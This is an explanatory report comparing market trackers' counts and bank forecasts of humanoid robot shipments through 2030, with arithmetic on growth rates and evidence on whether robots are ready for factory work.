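# Humanoid robot shipments around 2030: the forecasts and why they disagree

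## What counts as a shipped humanoid robot, and how many there have been

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso and two arms. Many walk on two legs, while others roll on a wheeled base. Companies hope that a robot shaped like a person can work in buildings designed for people, so that one model could do many jobs. A general-purpose robot, whatever its shape, can do many different tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each, and few humanoids can do this yet. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expected only a small proportion of the robots of 2026 to complete even simple tasks on their own outside entertainment and robot training, according to Tyler Durden's *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026), a post on the finance blog ZeroHedge.

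Sales of humanoid robots rose sharply from a very low level in 2025, mostly in China. Forecasts for 2030 from banks, market research firms and forecasting platforms range from tens of thousands of robots a year to well over a million. Part of the disagreement is about how many robots have already shipped. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to about 18,600, and the highest published figure for the first half of 2026 is more than twice the lowest.

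### Legs, wheels and size

The market research firm IDC counts some robots without legs as humanoids. Tarre (2026), in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, describes its category as machines of human or partly human form, "typically with a torso, head and two arms". IDC divides them into full-size bipeds, small and medium bipeds, and wheeled humanoids. The threshold for full size is 1.5 metres, according to 张, in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. Full-size bipeds brought in 41.6% of the market's revenue in 2025, smaller bipeds about 25%, and everything else roughly a third.

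Full-size robots matter much less when shipments are counted by unit. AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025 by IDC's count, but only 1,300 of them were full-size, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported. No other maker shipped more full-size robots that year, though.

Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, is just as inclusive. Its half-year release (2026) lists product lines that include the Galbot S1, a wheeled two-armed machine for heavy loads, and the small AgiBot X series and Unitree G1, which sell to performers and laboratories. Bumi, from the Chinese firm Noetix, is at the bottom of the price range and costs less than $1,600, but it adds as much to a unit count as a full-size robot on a car production line. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) explains that Bumi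 was designed for interaction and agile movement, not for factory or service tasks.

### Shipments, production, orders and installed base

Shipments are the robots that makers deliver to customers in a year. Press reports often list other quantities alongside shipments as if they were the same.

Production counts every robot that leaves the assembly line, sold or not. AgiBot's cumulative production had reached 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's estimates of AgiBot's shipments from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026 add up to about 19,400, which is close to the production figure, so there is little sign that AgiBot has a large unsold stock.

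Orders exceed deliveries. IDC put cumulative orders at more than 35,000 by the end of 2025, against nearly 18,000 robots delivered that year. Customers can cancel or postpone orders, and makers have an incentive to announce large ones. Company targets are an even less reliable guide to shipments. In July, AgiBot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that it shipped roughly 14,300 in the first nine months. To reach the bottom of its range, it would have to deliver over 25,000 in the fourth quarter, more than all makers shipped worldwide in the third.

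The installed base is the number of robots in use at a given time, which equals all past shipments minus the robots that have broken down or gone into storage. Counterpoint reported 16,000 "installations" for 2025, which sounds like an addition to the installed base. It later forecast more than 50,000 shipments for 2026, an increase of 210%, which implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025. The firm seems to have used "installations" and "shipments" for the same figure.

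The same release also raises the question of whether a robot counts if its maker keeps it. Counterpoint Research gave Tesla nearly 5% of the 2025 total, or close to 800 robots. According to IDC, Tesla's humanoid was still in internal testing and so had no customers. Counterpoint therefore probably counts robots that Tesla built for its own use.

### Rival counts for 2025

The lowest of the main estimates is from Omdia, a London technology consultancy, which in January expected a total of about 13,000 for the year, according to TechNode. Counterpoint estimates 16,000, and the research group Epoch AI estimates about the same. IDC estimates about 18,000 and UBS about 18,600.

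| Robots shipped in 2025 | Omdia | Counterpoint | IDC | UBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 5,100 | about 5,200 | about 5,000 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | about 4,300 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
| All other makers | about 3,600 | about 6,600 | about 7,800 | about 8,600 |
| World | about 13,000 | about 16,000 | about 18,000 | about 18,600 |

(The Counterpoint column applies the firm's percentage shares to its total, and the row for other makers is what remains after subtraction.)

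The four trackers nearly agree on AgiBot. They differ by up to 800 robots on Unitree, a Hangzhou company that is AgiBot's main rival, and Unitree's own figure is higher than any of theirs. The company announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and had taken orders for more than that. Based on that number, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) ranks Unitree first in the world, while the trackers rank AgiBot first. Omdia may have moved partway toward Unitree's figure, since by June *Fortune* (2026) was citing Omdia for more than 5,000 robots from each of the two companies.

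Small makers outside the top two, though, account for most of the gap between Omdia and UBS, 5,000 of the 5,600 robots. Omdia placed Leju Robotics of Shenzhen, for example, among makers with 150 to 500 robots each, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, while IDC credited it with around 1,000. IDC also gave around 1,000 each to Noetix and Booster Robotics (Tarre uses literal translations of their Chinese names, Songyan Dynamics and Accelerated Evolution). Chinese firms released more than 330 humanoid products in 2025, according to a vice minister of industry quoted by CGTN. A tracker that closely follows a dozen companies will miss some of those products and find far fewer than one that includes every small robot with a head and arms.

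American makers add little to the totals, but estimates of their shipments differ even more in proportion. IDC put shipments by Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in the tens, while Omdia put Figure, Agility and Tesla at 150 to 500 each. The most likely explanation is again that Omdia counted robots that were in pilots or that the makers had kept.

### The first nine months of 2026

All the trackers agree that shipments multiplied again in the first half of 2026. The research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) counted about 19,100 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives IDC's figures by maker.

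| First half of 2026 | SAG | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 8,400 | about 9,700 | over 8,600 |
| Unitree | about 5,900 | over 7,000 | roughly 5,000 |
| All other makers | about 4,800 | 5,000 to 6,000 | about 11,000 |
| World | about 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 272% | nearly 300% | 432% |

IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree, so its count is not just the other two counts with more robots added. The difference again comes from the smaller makers, for which IDC counts about twice as many robots as SAG or Counterpoint. Some of these may be cheap small humanoids for private buyers. In this half-year, IDC recorded the first real sales to households, which were of small models offered online for children's education and companionship, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

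The makers' own figures do not settle how many robots have shipped. In late September AgiBot told the business newspaper Yicai that it had shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half of the year, which matches IDC's figure (胡, 2026, *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*). A month later the company, citing Counterpoint, told the Global Times that it had shipped 9,700.

Two Chinese industry bodies published much higher numbers. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a report by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 that put China's shipments above 40,000. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped between 13,600 and 16,700. For the higher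 total to be right, the other Chinese makers would have had to ship well over 20,000 robots in six months, about double what even IDC found. Both bodies exist to promote the industry, so their totals deserve less weight than the trackers'.

IDC's revenue figures suggest that the mix of models strongly affects the average price of a humanoid robot. According to Koetsier, the average price fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. But IDC's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $440 million on 18,000 robots, or about $24,000 each. Unless IDC has since revised its numbers, the average must have dropped to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then risen again. A surge in shipments of small, cheap robots late in 2025 would produce that pattern, whereas falling manufacturing costs alone wouldn't explain the later rise.

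Counterpoint's newest count puts third-quarter shipments at more than 16,000 robots and the total for the first nine months at over 38,000, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026), a Russian agency report of the firm's December release. AgiBot's share fell to 28.8% and Unitree's to 26.1%, while UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker with a strong position in car factories, jumped to 19.8%. UBTECH's share amounts to about 3,200 robots in the quarter, compared with roughly 1,000 in the previous six months.

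Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 for the full year now looks cautious, since fourth-quarter shipments could be 25% lower than the third quarter's and the total would still reach it. SAG expects nearly 60,000. Other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. In February, UBS's base case was 30,000 robots, and its most optimistic "blue-sky" case was 40,000. In April, the research firm TrendForce predicted in *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) that Chinese output would grow by up to 94% over the year. Output is not the same as shipments, but deliveries in the first nine months were already more than twice the 2025 total, so that prediction could come true only if Chinese makers had built far more robots in 2025 than they delivered.

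In the first half of 2026, Chinese makers accounted for 95% of humanoid robot shipments by IDC's count and more than 97% by SAG's. Chinese customers received about 78% of shipments according to IDC and more than 85% according to SAG. A change in Chinese demand, especially from local governments and state companies, would therefore affect the world total almost immediately.

### Who buys the robots

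In 2025 the largest group of buyers wanted humanoid robots for entertainment and commercial performances. Next came research and education, then data collection, then exhibitions and reception desks, and last manufacturing and warehouses. Data collection takes place in centres, many of them government-funded, where people guide robots through tasks and record the movements to train AI models. Performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of the year's robots, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

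The trackers seem to contradict each other on how humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 are used. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at more than 60% of shipments. SAG puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. The two shares add up to more than 130%, so they can't both be right if the trackers use the same categories.

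Counterpoint's remaining categories are service and guidance (about 19%), manufacturing (13%), and warehousing and logistics (5%). All three would count as industrial or commercial under any definition, and they total 37%. To reach SAG's figure, another third of all shipments would have to be reclassified from entertainment, data and research. Some of those shipments plausibly qualify. A firm that rents out dancing robots for shop openings is a commercial customer, and Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's X2 is widespread in that rental trade. A company that buys robots to record training data might also count as an industrial customer.

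Differences of category can account for most of the gap only if SAG counts a large share of AgiBot's many performing robots as commercial. In TechRepublic's account, however, SAG contrasts AgiBot's industrial and commercial customers with the research, education and performance uses that make up a good part of Unitree's sales, as if performance were not commercial. Unitree alone holds 31% of SAG's total. If less than 30% of all robots went to non-commercial uses, Unitree's laboratory and stage customers could account for most of that share, leaving little room for AgiBot's performing robots. SAG therefore probably counts many of those as commercial, unless it has quite different information about who bought them.

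IDC's breakdown supports Counterpoint's. IDC attributes 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to research and education, performances and government data centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. That leaves about 7,600 robots for all other uses, close to the little over 8,000 implied by Counterpoint's 37%. Because the two firms agree closely on this number, even though their totals differ by thousands, and both name the uses they mean, their split is the better guide to how many robots do a job. Counterpoint's shares imply that factories and warehouses took about 4,000 robots in the half-year.

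In the third quarter most of the growth came from shops, amusement parks and public transport. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026, and Galbot's pharmacy robot project with the delivery company Meituan has gone from a pilot to regular operation, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint's associate director Ethan Qi judged that industrial use was still mostly experimental.

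### Growth rates and takeoff

Forecasts state growth in several ways, and a little arithmetic makes them comparable. The annual multiplier is one year's shipments divided by those of the year before. It is easy to confuse with percentage growth: shipments that rise *by* 300% have grown fourfold, so the multiplier is 4. The doubling time T is the time in which yearly shipments double if growth stays constant. With m for the annual multiplier and T in years,

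T = ln 2 / ln m

and shipments t years after a starting year are

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T)

where N(0) is the number shipped in the starting year.

Counterpoint gives a figure of 16,000 robots for 2025 and forecasts 50,000 for 2026. The multiplier is 50,000 / 16,000, or about 3.1, and the doubling time is 0.69 / 1.14, or about 0.61 years (a little over seven months). If that pace held until 2030, yearly shipments would reach 16,000 × 2^(5/0.61), about 4.8 million. They would reach 16,000 × 2^5, or 512,000, with a doubling time of one year, and about 90,000 with a doubling time of two years.

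Those three results cover nearly the whole range of published forecasts for 2030, and all of them start from the same count. The starting count matters far less than the growth rate. UBS's count for 2025, 18,600, is 1.43 times Omdia's 13,000, or about half a doubling. If shipments double every year, the entire disagreement over 2025 changes when they reach any given level by about six months.

Confusing shipments with installed base causes a larger error. If shipments start at 16,000 in 2025 and double every year, they total just over a million through 2030, about twice the shipments in 2030 alone. A forecast of "a million robots by 2030" can mean a million shipped that year or an installed base of a million, which at this growth rate implies only about half as many shipped that year.

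Takeoff here means the point at which yearly shipments reach the hundreds of thousands and most buyers want the robot for the work it does. The first condition may be met soon. Growing from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 200,000 takes two doublings, or about 15 months at the present pace and two years if the doubling time lengthens to a year. That growth would not necessarily meet the second condition. Performing robots are there to entertain, and robots in data centres need a person to guide them, so neither replaces any labour. Cheap companion robots and rented dancing robots could carry shipments past 200,000 a year while factories are still running pilots.

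## Goldman Sachs: from 256,000 to 890,000 robots in 2030

The American investment bank Goldman Sachs published its first forecast of humanoid robot sales in 2022 and has raised it at least twice since. Its base case, the outcome its analysts think most likely, is now 890,000 robots shipped in 2030 and about 6.5 million in 2035. As recently as the start of August 2026, it was 256,000 in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035. The analysts expect most of these robots to earn back their price by replacing labour, so the forecast depends on robots doing useful work, which few of them do today.

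### From $6 billion to $38 billion

Goldman Sachs published its first report in early November 2022. On the day of release, Electrek (2022), a news site about electric vehicles, highlighted the report's figure of a $154 billion market by 2035. That figure came from Goldman's blue-sky scenario, in which robot makers completely overcome the problems of design, cost and public acceptance. The bank's own summary, *Humanoid Robots*, leads with a far smaller estimate of a market of $6 billion or more within 10 to 15 years, enough to fill 4% of the expected shortage of US factory workers by 2030.

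No humanoid robot had yet been a commercial success, and existing ones ran for only an hour or two on a charge. The analysts calculated that production costs would have to fall by 15 to 20% a year for a robot to pay for itself in two years. If costs fell that fast and several technical advances were made, humanoids could make economic sense in factories between 2025 and 2028, and in homes between 2030 and 2035.

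Fourteen months later, Du and Isayama (2024), in *Humanoid Robot*, raised the 2035 forecast to a $38 billion market and shipments of 1.4 million robots, about four times the earlier shipment figure. For 2030 they expected more than 250,000 robots, almost all for industry, according to Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024).

Progress in AI had surprised the analysts most. In 2023 Google introduced RT-2, a model that lets a robot follow instructions in ordinary language by interpreting what its cameras see. Tesla was training its humanoid, Optimus, "end to end", with a neural network working out the movements itself instead of following rules written by engineers. Du and Isayama expected such training to shorten the time between robot models. They also noted that Google had needed a year and a half to collect the movement data for RT-2.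 Goldman's analysts now consider the difficulty of collecting such data the main obstacle.

The other reason was cost. Du and Isayama estimated that the parts for an advanced humanoid had fallen from about $250,000 to $150,000 in a year, and those for a simple one from $50,000 to $30,000. The first report had forecast that a 40% drop like this would take two to three years. The drop came mainly from makers switching from the best-performing components, of the kind found in laboratories, to cheaper ones from a wider range of suppliers. Each maker can do this only once, so the 40% is a poor guide to later years.

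Although the cost of parts fell, the forecast price did not. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for the 2035 market more than sixfold and its forecast for shipments four- or fivefold, so the implied revenue per robot rose by at least 30%.

### How the 2024 model works

Du and Isayama estimated when a robot becomes worth buying by charting its falling price against the value of the work it produces, each drawn as a band. The robot pays for itself once the bands cross. On this chart, factory robots become viable between 2024 and 2027, a year earlier than in the first report, and household robots between 2028 and 2031.

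Where the crossing falls depends heavily on an assumption in the chart's notes that a robot is twice as efficient as a human worker. A robot that only matched a person would produce half as much value, so its price would have to fall much further before it paid for itself. Du and Isayama could estimate the price from the parts on sale in 2023, but they had no working robots whose efficiency they could measure.

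To check whether there would be enough demand, Goldman's analysts estimated how many robots it would take to replace 5, 10 or 15% of the workers in five groups of jobs. Four of the groups are dangerous occupations, and the fifth is car manufacturing.

| Robots needed worldwide | 5% of workers | 10% of workers | 15% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 514,000 | 1,029,000 | 1,543,000 |
| Car manufacturing | 434,000 | 867,000 | 1,301,000 |
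| Hazardous chemicals | 98,000 | 198,000 | 296,000 |
| Disaster rescue | 89,000 | 178,000 | 269,000 |
| Nuclear reactor maintenance | 11,000 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | about 1.1 million | about 2.3 million | about 3.4 million |

The numbers of workers come largely from official statistics, but the percentages are assumptions. Du and Isayama present the exercise as a sensitivity test, not a prediction of how many workers robots will replace. They chose dangerous jobs because employers struggle to fill them and might pay more for a robot that can do them. In 2021, for example, American coal mines had 16.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with about 3.5 for all American workers.

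Coal mining accounts for 45% of the robots in the table. This is an odd basis for a forecast because mines are dark, wet and uneven, and Du and Isayama saw the clearest demand in structured settings such as electric car assembly.

The table shows the number of robots in use, not annual shipments. Goldman assumed that a robot lasts five years, so the robots in use in 2035 would be those shipped from 2031 onward. If shipments grew at a steady rate from 256,000 in 2030 to 1.4 million in 2035, that would be about 4 million robots. Du and Isayama expected robots to cover 10 to 15% of the jobs in the table, or 2.3 to 3.4 million. These figures are consistent if the remaining robots are used for jobs outside the table.

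Many of those would have to be in homes. In the base case, sales to consumers pass a million a year in "just over a decade", or around 2035, when they would make up most of the total. Yet Du and Isayama left open whether a general-purpose robot could ever handle household tasks such as caring for the elderly. The 2030 forecast didn't depend on the answer, because it included hardly any household robots.

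Goldman also described outcomes better and worse than its base case. In the first report's bear case, companies might abandon the market by 2028. By 2024 Du and Isayama thought this unlikely, and their new bear case was a two-year delay in the mass production of advanced robots. Their bull case had shipments reaching a million in 2031, four years earlier than they had previously thought possible. In the blue-sky scenario, humanoids would become as common a purchase as smartphones and electric cars, and would relieve shortages of factory workers and carers.

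### The revision of August 2026

Goldman's forecasts for 2030 and 2035 seem to have stayed the same for more than two and a half years, even as shipments grew rapidly in China. *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (Goldman Sachs, June 2026) forecasts that Korean companies will be directly or indirectly involved in 30% of world production in 2035, or 412,000 robots, which implies a world total of just under 1.4 million. *高盛：AI下一主线从算力转向人形机器人* (李, 11 August) still reported a Goldman forecast of 76,000 robots in 2027 and 502,000 in 2032, which is consistent with the forecasts for 2030 and 2035.

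At the end of the month, Eric Sheridan, who covers internet and e-commerce companies for Goldman, sent clients an 80-page report on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, by 龙, gives the old and new figures, and *高盛大幅上調出貨量 人形機器人2030年料達89萬台*, in the newspaper 香港商報, matches them.

| Goldman's base case | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
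| Shipments in 2026 | 51,000 | 75,000 |
| Shipments in 2030 | 256,000 | 890,000 |
| Shipments in 2035 | 1.4 million | about 6.5 million |
| Market in 2035 | $38 billion | $138 billion |
| Implied revenue per robot in 2035 | about $27,000 | about $21,300 |

Goldman's new forecast for 2026 is almost the same as its old one for 2027, so in the near term it expects shipments to reach a given level only a year earlier. The gap then widens because the new forecast assumes faster growth. Under the old forecast, shipments would have reached 890,000 around late 2033, almost four years later than under the new one.

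Goldman's base case now exceeds its 2024 bull case. If shipments grow steadily between 2030 and 2035, they pass 1.3 million in 2031, compared with one million in the bull case. The projected market of $138 billion is also about 90% as large as the one in the 2022 blue-sky scenario, which required robot makers to overcome every obstacle.

A price of $21,300 is well below the cost of parts for even a simple humanoid in 2023, which was $30,000. It is closer to the 2025 average of about $24,000 by IDC's figures, but that average includes many small, cheap models. Goldman therefore has to assume that robots capable of warehouse and factory work will become as cheap as today's mix of working and entertainment robots. Chips would make up a good part of the price, since Sheridan puts them at $3,000 to $6,000 or more per robot.

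#### Warehouses, then car plants

Sheridan expects warehouses to be the first large market for general-purpose humanoids, led by Amazon and Walmart. Amazon already has more than a million robots at over 300 sites, and more than half of Walmart's online orders go through automated facilities. Goldman estimates that automation could save Amazon about $72 billion in the cost of serving customers by 2030.

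These figures are better evidence of demand for automation than of demand for humanoids. Counterpoint estimates that makers worldwide shipped only about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, so nearly all of Amazon's million robots must be other kinds of machine. Those machines also compete with humanoids, because a company that has already automated half of its order handling has less work left for them. The remaining work, though, may be what specialised machines do badly.

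The first report had mentioned warehouses as a field that ordinary industrial robots serve poorly, but the five job groups of 2024 did not include them. They did include car plants, which Sheridan puts second. Car-body welding is highly automated, but people still do much of the final assembly and parts sorting. In his scenarios, carmakers adopt humanoids at a rate of 10 to 50%, pay $20,000 to $60,000 for each and widen their gross margins by 1 to 6%. The gain would be smaller if they passed some of the savings on to car buyers. The scenarios assume that the robots can do the work and provide no evidence that they can.

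The five job groups in Goldman's 2024 table have about 23 million workers in total. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year from 890,000 in 2030 to 6.5 million in 2035, and robots still last five years, about 17 million robots would be in use by the end of 2035, equal to three-quarters of those workers. For Goldman's current forecast to hold, robots would therefore have to either replace a much larger share of these workers than Goldman considered in 2024 or find very large markets in warehouses, services and homes.

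Sheridan's report also includes a survey in which about 40% of executives expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their company's workflows within three to five years. The survey measures intentions, and general-purpose robots may not be humanoid, but the result suggests that many large companies will at least run trials.

#### The forecast for 2026

Goldman started from much the same count as the market trackers. It estimated 2025 shipments at 15,000 to 20,000, according to a machine-translated summary on the Chinese site taibo.cn. Shipments would have to rise about fourfold to reach 75,000 in 2026. Counterpoint estimates that makers shipped a little over 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would have to ship around 37,000 in the fourth quarter, more than twice as many as in the third. Using IDC's higher count would add perhaps a tenth to the total, far too little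 to close the gap.

The 2026 forecast of 51,000 that Goldman dropped in August now looks closer to the truth. If fourth-quarter shipments only equal the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000. A miss in 2026 would not rule out 890,000 in 2030, but reaching it would require faster growth than Sheridan forecast. Shipments of 55,000 would have to double every year to reach 880,000 by 2030, while Sheridan's forecast required them to grow by a factor of less than 1.9 a year over the same four years.

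The old forecast also came close for reasons that had little to do with its model. Du and Isayama expected buyers to want humanoids for dangerous jobs and car assembly, but most buyers so far have wanted them for other purposes, such as performances and research. The model's prediction that factory robots would become viable between 2024 and 2027 has been less accurate than its prediction of volume.

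### Goldman's own evidence on readiness

Jacqueline Du, lead author of the 2024 report, visited 14 robotics companies in Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Beijing with colleagues in May 2026. 李 reports that they found factory and warehouse deployments were still mostly proofs of concept, small trials in which a customer tests whether the robot can do a task. Robots had become agile and sturdy, as Unitree's dancing H1 had shown on Chinese television in 2025, but they were still too imprecise, inconsistent and expensive. The most serious gap was in autonomy, which requires a robot to understand its surroundings and to plan and complete a long series of movements in an uncontrolled environment.

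Data is the main reason for that gap. A language model can learn from text already on the internet, but somebody has to produce the records of force, torque and movement that a robot needs. Most of the companies Du visited thought large-scale sales would begin between 2027 and 2029, and that they would first need tens of millions of hours of good data and a model ready for customers.

Goldman's Korean analyst Do Hyoung Kim reached a similar conclusion from published tests of vision language models, which interpret images and text and help humanoids understand a scene. The models still did worse than people on simple tasks, such as finding a coffee pot, identifying its handle and working out how to pour. A specialised model beat models from the large American AI companies, and Kim's team thought it may have had better training data. Goldman Sachs expects a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which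 more robots in use produce more data, which improves the robots and raises sales. That would favour China, where 10,000 to 15,000 humanoids were already at work in 2025, compared with hundreds in the United States and in Korea.

This cycle is probably the best argument for the faster growth in the August forecast, but many of the robots now in use don't contribute much to it. A robot that repeats a dance routine in an amusement park produces little data about picking up parts, so the cycle depends on the smaller number of robots that people guide through real tasks or that work in factory trials.

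Goldman also warns that progress could slow if the developers of powerful AI systems voluntarily limited their work because of safety concerns, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*.

In its newest report, on Chinese robot makers, the bank keeps its forecast for 2035 but puts the commercial turning point later than the companies did in May. According to 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026), a short news item from 1 December, companies will test robots in industrial and commercial settings from 2027 to 2029, and large-scale commercial use will begin between 2030 and 2035 as the technology matures and costs fall. In its 2024 report, the bank expected factory robots to be economically viable by 2027 at the latest.

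The same report implies that makers outside China will gain a much larger share of the market. Goldman expects China to ship 3.33 million humanoids in 2035, just over 51% of the world total of 6.5 million, and to keep 77% of them at home. Makers elsewhere would therefore ship more than 3 million. Judging by the trackers' figures, they shipped between 500 and 1,300 in the first half of 2026. If they fail to catch up, Chinese makers would have to sell far more abroad than Goldman expects, or the world would fall well short of that total.

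The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2030. Growth at a constant rate from 75,000 robots in 2026 to 890,000 in 2030 would mean about 140,000 in 2027, 260,000 in 2028 and 480,000 in 2029. Nearly 900,000 robots would ship in those three years, when, by Goldman's account, customers are still testing whether robots are worth buying, and trials on that scale seem unlikely. Performers, schools, laboratories and data centres could take many of the robots, but then the forecast would no longer rest on the labour savings that Goldman uses to justify it.

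## Morgan Stanley on China and Bank of America on the world

For 2030, Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 humanoid robots and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Morgan Stanley's figure covers only China, and only robots sold to outside customers, while Bank of America's covers the world. Press reports often quote the two forecasts side by side.

The difference in geographic coverage explains only part of the gap. If both forecasts came true, China would account for 37% of world shipments in 2030, whereas Chinese makers now account for about 95%. Even if China's share were 51%, as Goldman Sachs expects for 2035, Morgan Stanley's forecast for China would imply only about 870,000 robots worldwide.

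### Morgan Stanley's three forecasts for 2026

Morgan Stanley first forecast 14,000 robots for China in 2026, then raised that to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). In June the bank also raised its forecast for 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000. These figures exclude prototypes, trials that come before an order, and robots that makers keep for their own use, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

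The bank's new forecast for 2030 is higher because it starts from a higher level in 2026, not because the bank expects faster growth. Shipments grow by a factor of 1.73 a year in the new forecast, from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, compared with 1.75 in the old one, from 28,000 to 262,000. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, assumed faster growth when it revised its forecast in August.

Morgan Stanley's published growth rate of 106% a year doesn't show this slowdown because it is measured from 2025. The bank counted about 12,000 robots that year, judging by the 133% growth to 28,000 reported in tech360.tv's *China Humanoid Robot Sales Forecast Doubles Amid Falling Production Costs*. Shipments would therefore more than quadruple in 2026 and then grow by about 73% a year.

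The forecast of 50,000 is easier to reach if "China's shipments" means all robots shipped by Chinese makers than if it means only those that stay in China. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, Infox.ru reported. If Chinese makers kept their 95% share from the first half, they shipped about 36,000 of these and need to ship another 14,000 in the fourth quarter, slightly fewer than in the third. If the forecast covers only robots that stay in China, the total so far is between 30,000 and 32,000, and Chinese customers would have to take at least 18,000 in the fourth quarter, after about 13,000 in the third.

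#### Small robots now, large ones later

Morgan Stanley expects full-size robots to rise from 30% of shipments in 2026 to 50% in 2027 and 70% in 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *China’s robot rush*. Half-size models such as Unitree's G1 make up about 70% of the bank's forecast for 2026 and go mainly to entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer service.

With steady growth in the total, those shares imply that shipments of half-size robots rise only from 35,000 in 2026 to about 45,000 in 2028, while shipments of full-size robots rise from 15,000 to about 105,000. Nearly all the growth would come from full-size robots, which are still a minority of sales. Morgan Stanley expects them to sell because robots will get better at handling objects. If robots don't improve in this way, shipments of half-size robots would have to grow much faster than the bank expects for the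 total to reach its forecast.

The larger robots also keep the average price up. Morgan Stanley values the Chinese market at $2 billion in 2026, or about $40,000 per robot, and $15 billion in 2030, or about $34,000 per robot. It expects the average price to fall by 15% in 2026, then rise by 5% in 2027 and 2% in 2028 as buyers move to full-size models, even though shipments grow rapidly in those two years. The average would then have to fall by about 11% a year in 2029 and 2030 to reach $34,000.

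### Why Morgan Stanley raised its forecast

Sheng Zhong, the Morgan Stanley analyst behind the China forecast, gave three reasons for the June revision: early commercial use had gone well, the government was supporting the industry, and parts suppliers were reporting strong demand. The most detailed account is *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The largest commercial example is a 6.8 billion yuan (about $940 million) order by State Grid, the state-owned electricity company. It covers 8,500 machines: 500 humanoids, 5,000 four-legged robots, and 3,000 two-armed robots, some of which a tracker with a broad definition might count as humanoids. The order is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants mobile robots for its work, but its 500 humanoids equal only 1% of Morgan Stanley's forecast for the year.

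China Post and the courier SF Express have also begun using humanoids from the Chinese maker Robotera in their logistics centres. Customers usually need several months to test a robot, so Morgan Stanley expected trials that began in the first half of 2026 to lead to bulk orders from the second half onward. Third-quarter shipments only partly matched this expectation. UBTECH's shipments jumped, but most of the quarter's growth came from settings other than factories and warehouses.

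The evidence from suppliers is about capacity. Leaderdrive makes harmonic reducers, compact gearboxes for a robot's joints. It could make 50,000 a month in the first quarter of 2026 and about 70,000 by June, and it planned to reach 100,000 to 120,000 by the end of the year. A typical full-size humanoid needs around 16, so 120,000 a month would be enough for about 90,000 robots a year if Leaderdrive sold none to makers of other machines. Leadshine, which makes motors for robot joints, expected to ship about a million in 2026, up from 120,000 in 2025.

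These plans make it less likely that a parts shortage will hold back shipments in the next year or two. They are weaker evidence of demand, because suppliers are expanding in response to robot makers' announcements of mass production. Morgan Stanley cites both the announcements and the expansion as reasons to raise its forecast, but if the robot makers have overestimated their sales, their suppliers have too.

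### Bank of America's path to 1.2 million

Bank of America forecasts world shipments year by year. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026), published in March by the bank's think tank, gives these figures from its analysts:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shipments | 20,000 | 90,000 | 290,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 1.2 million | 10 million |
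| Annual multiplier | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

(The multipliers follow from the bank's rounded shipment figures.)

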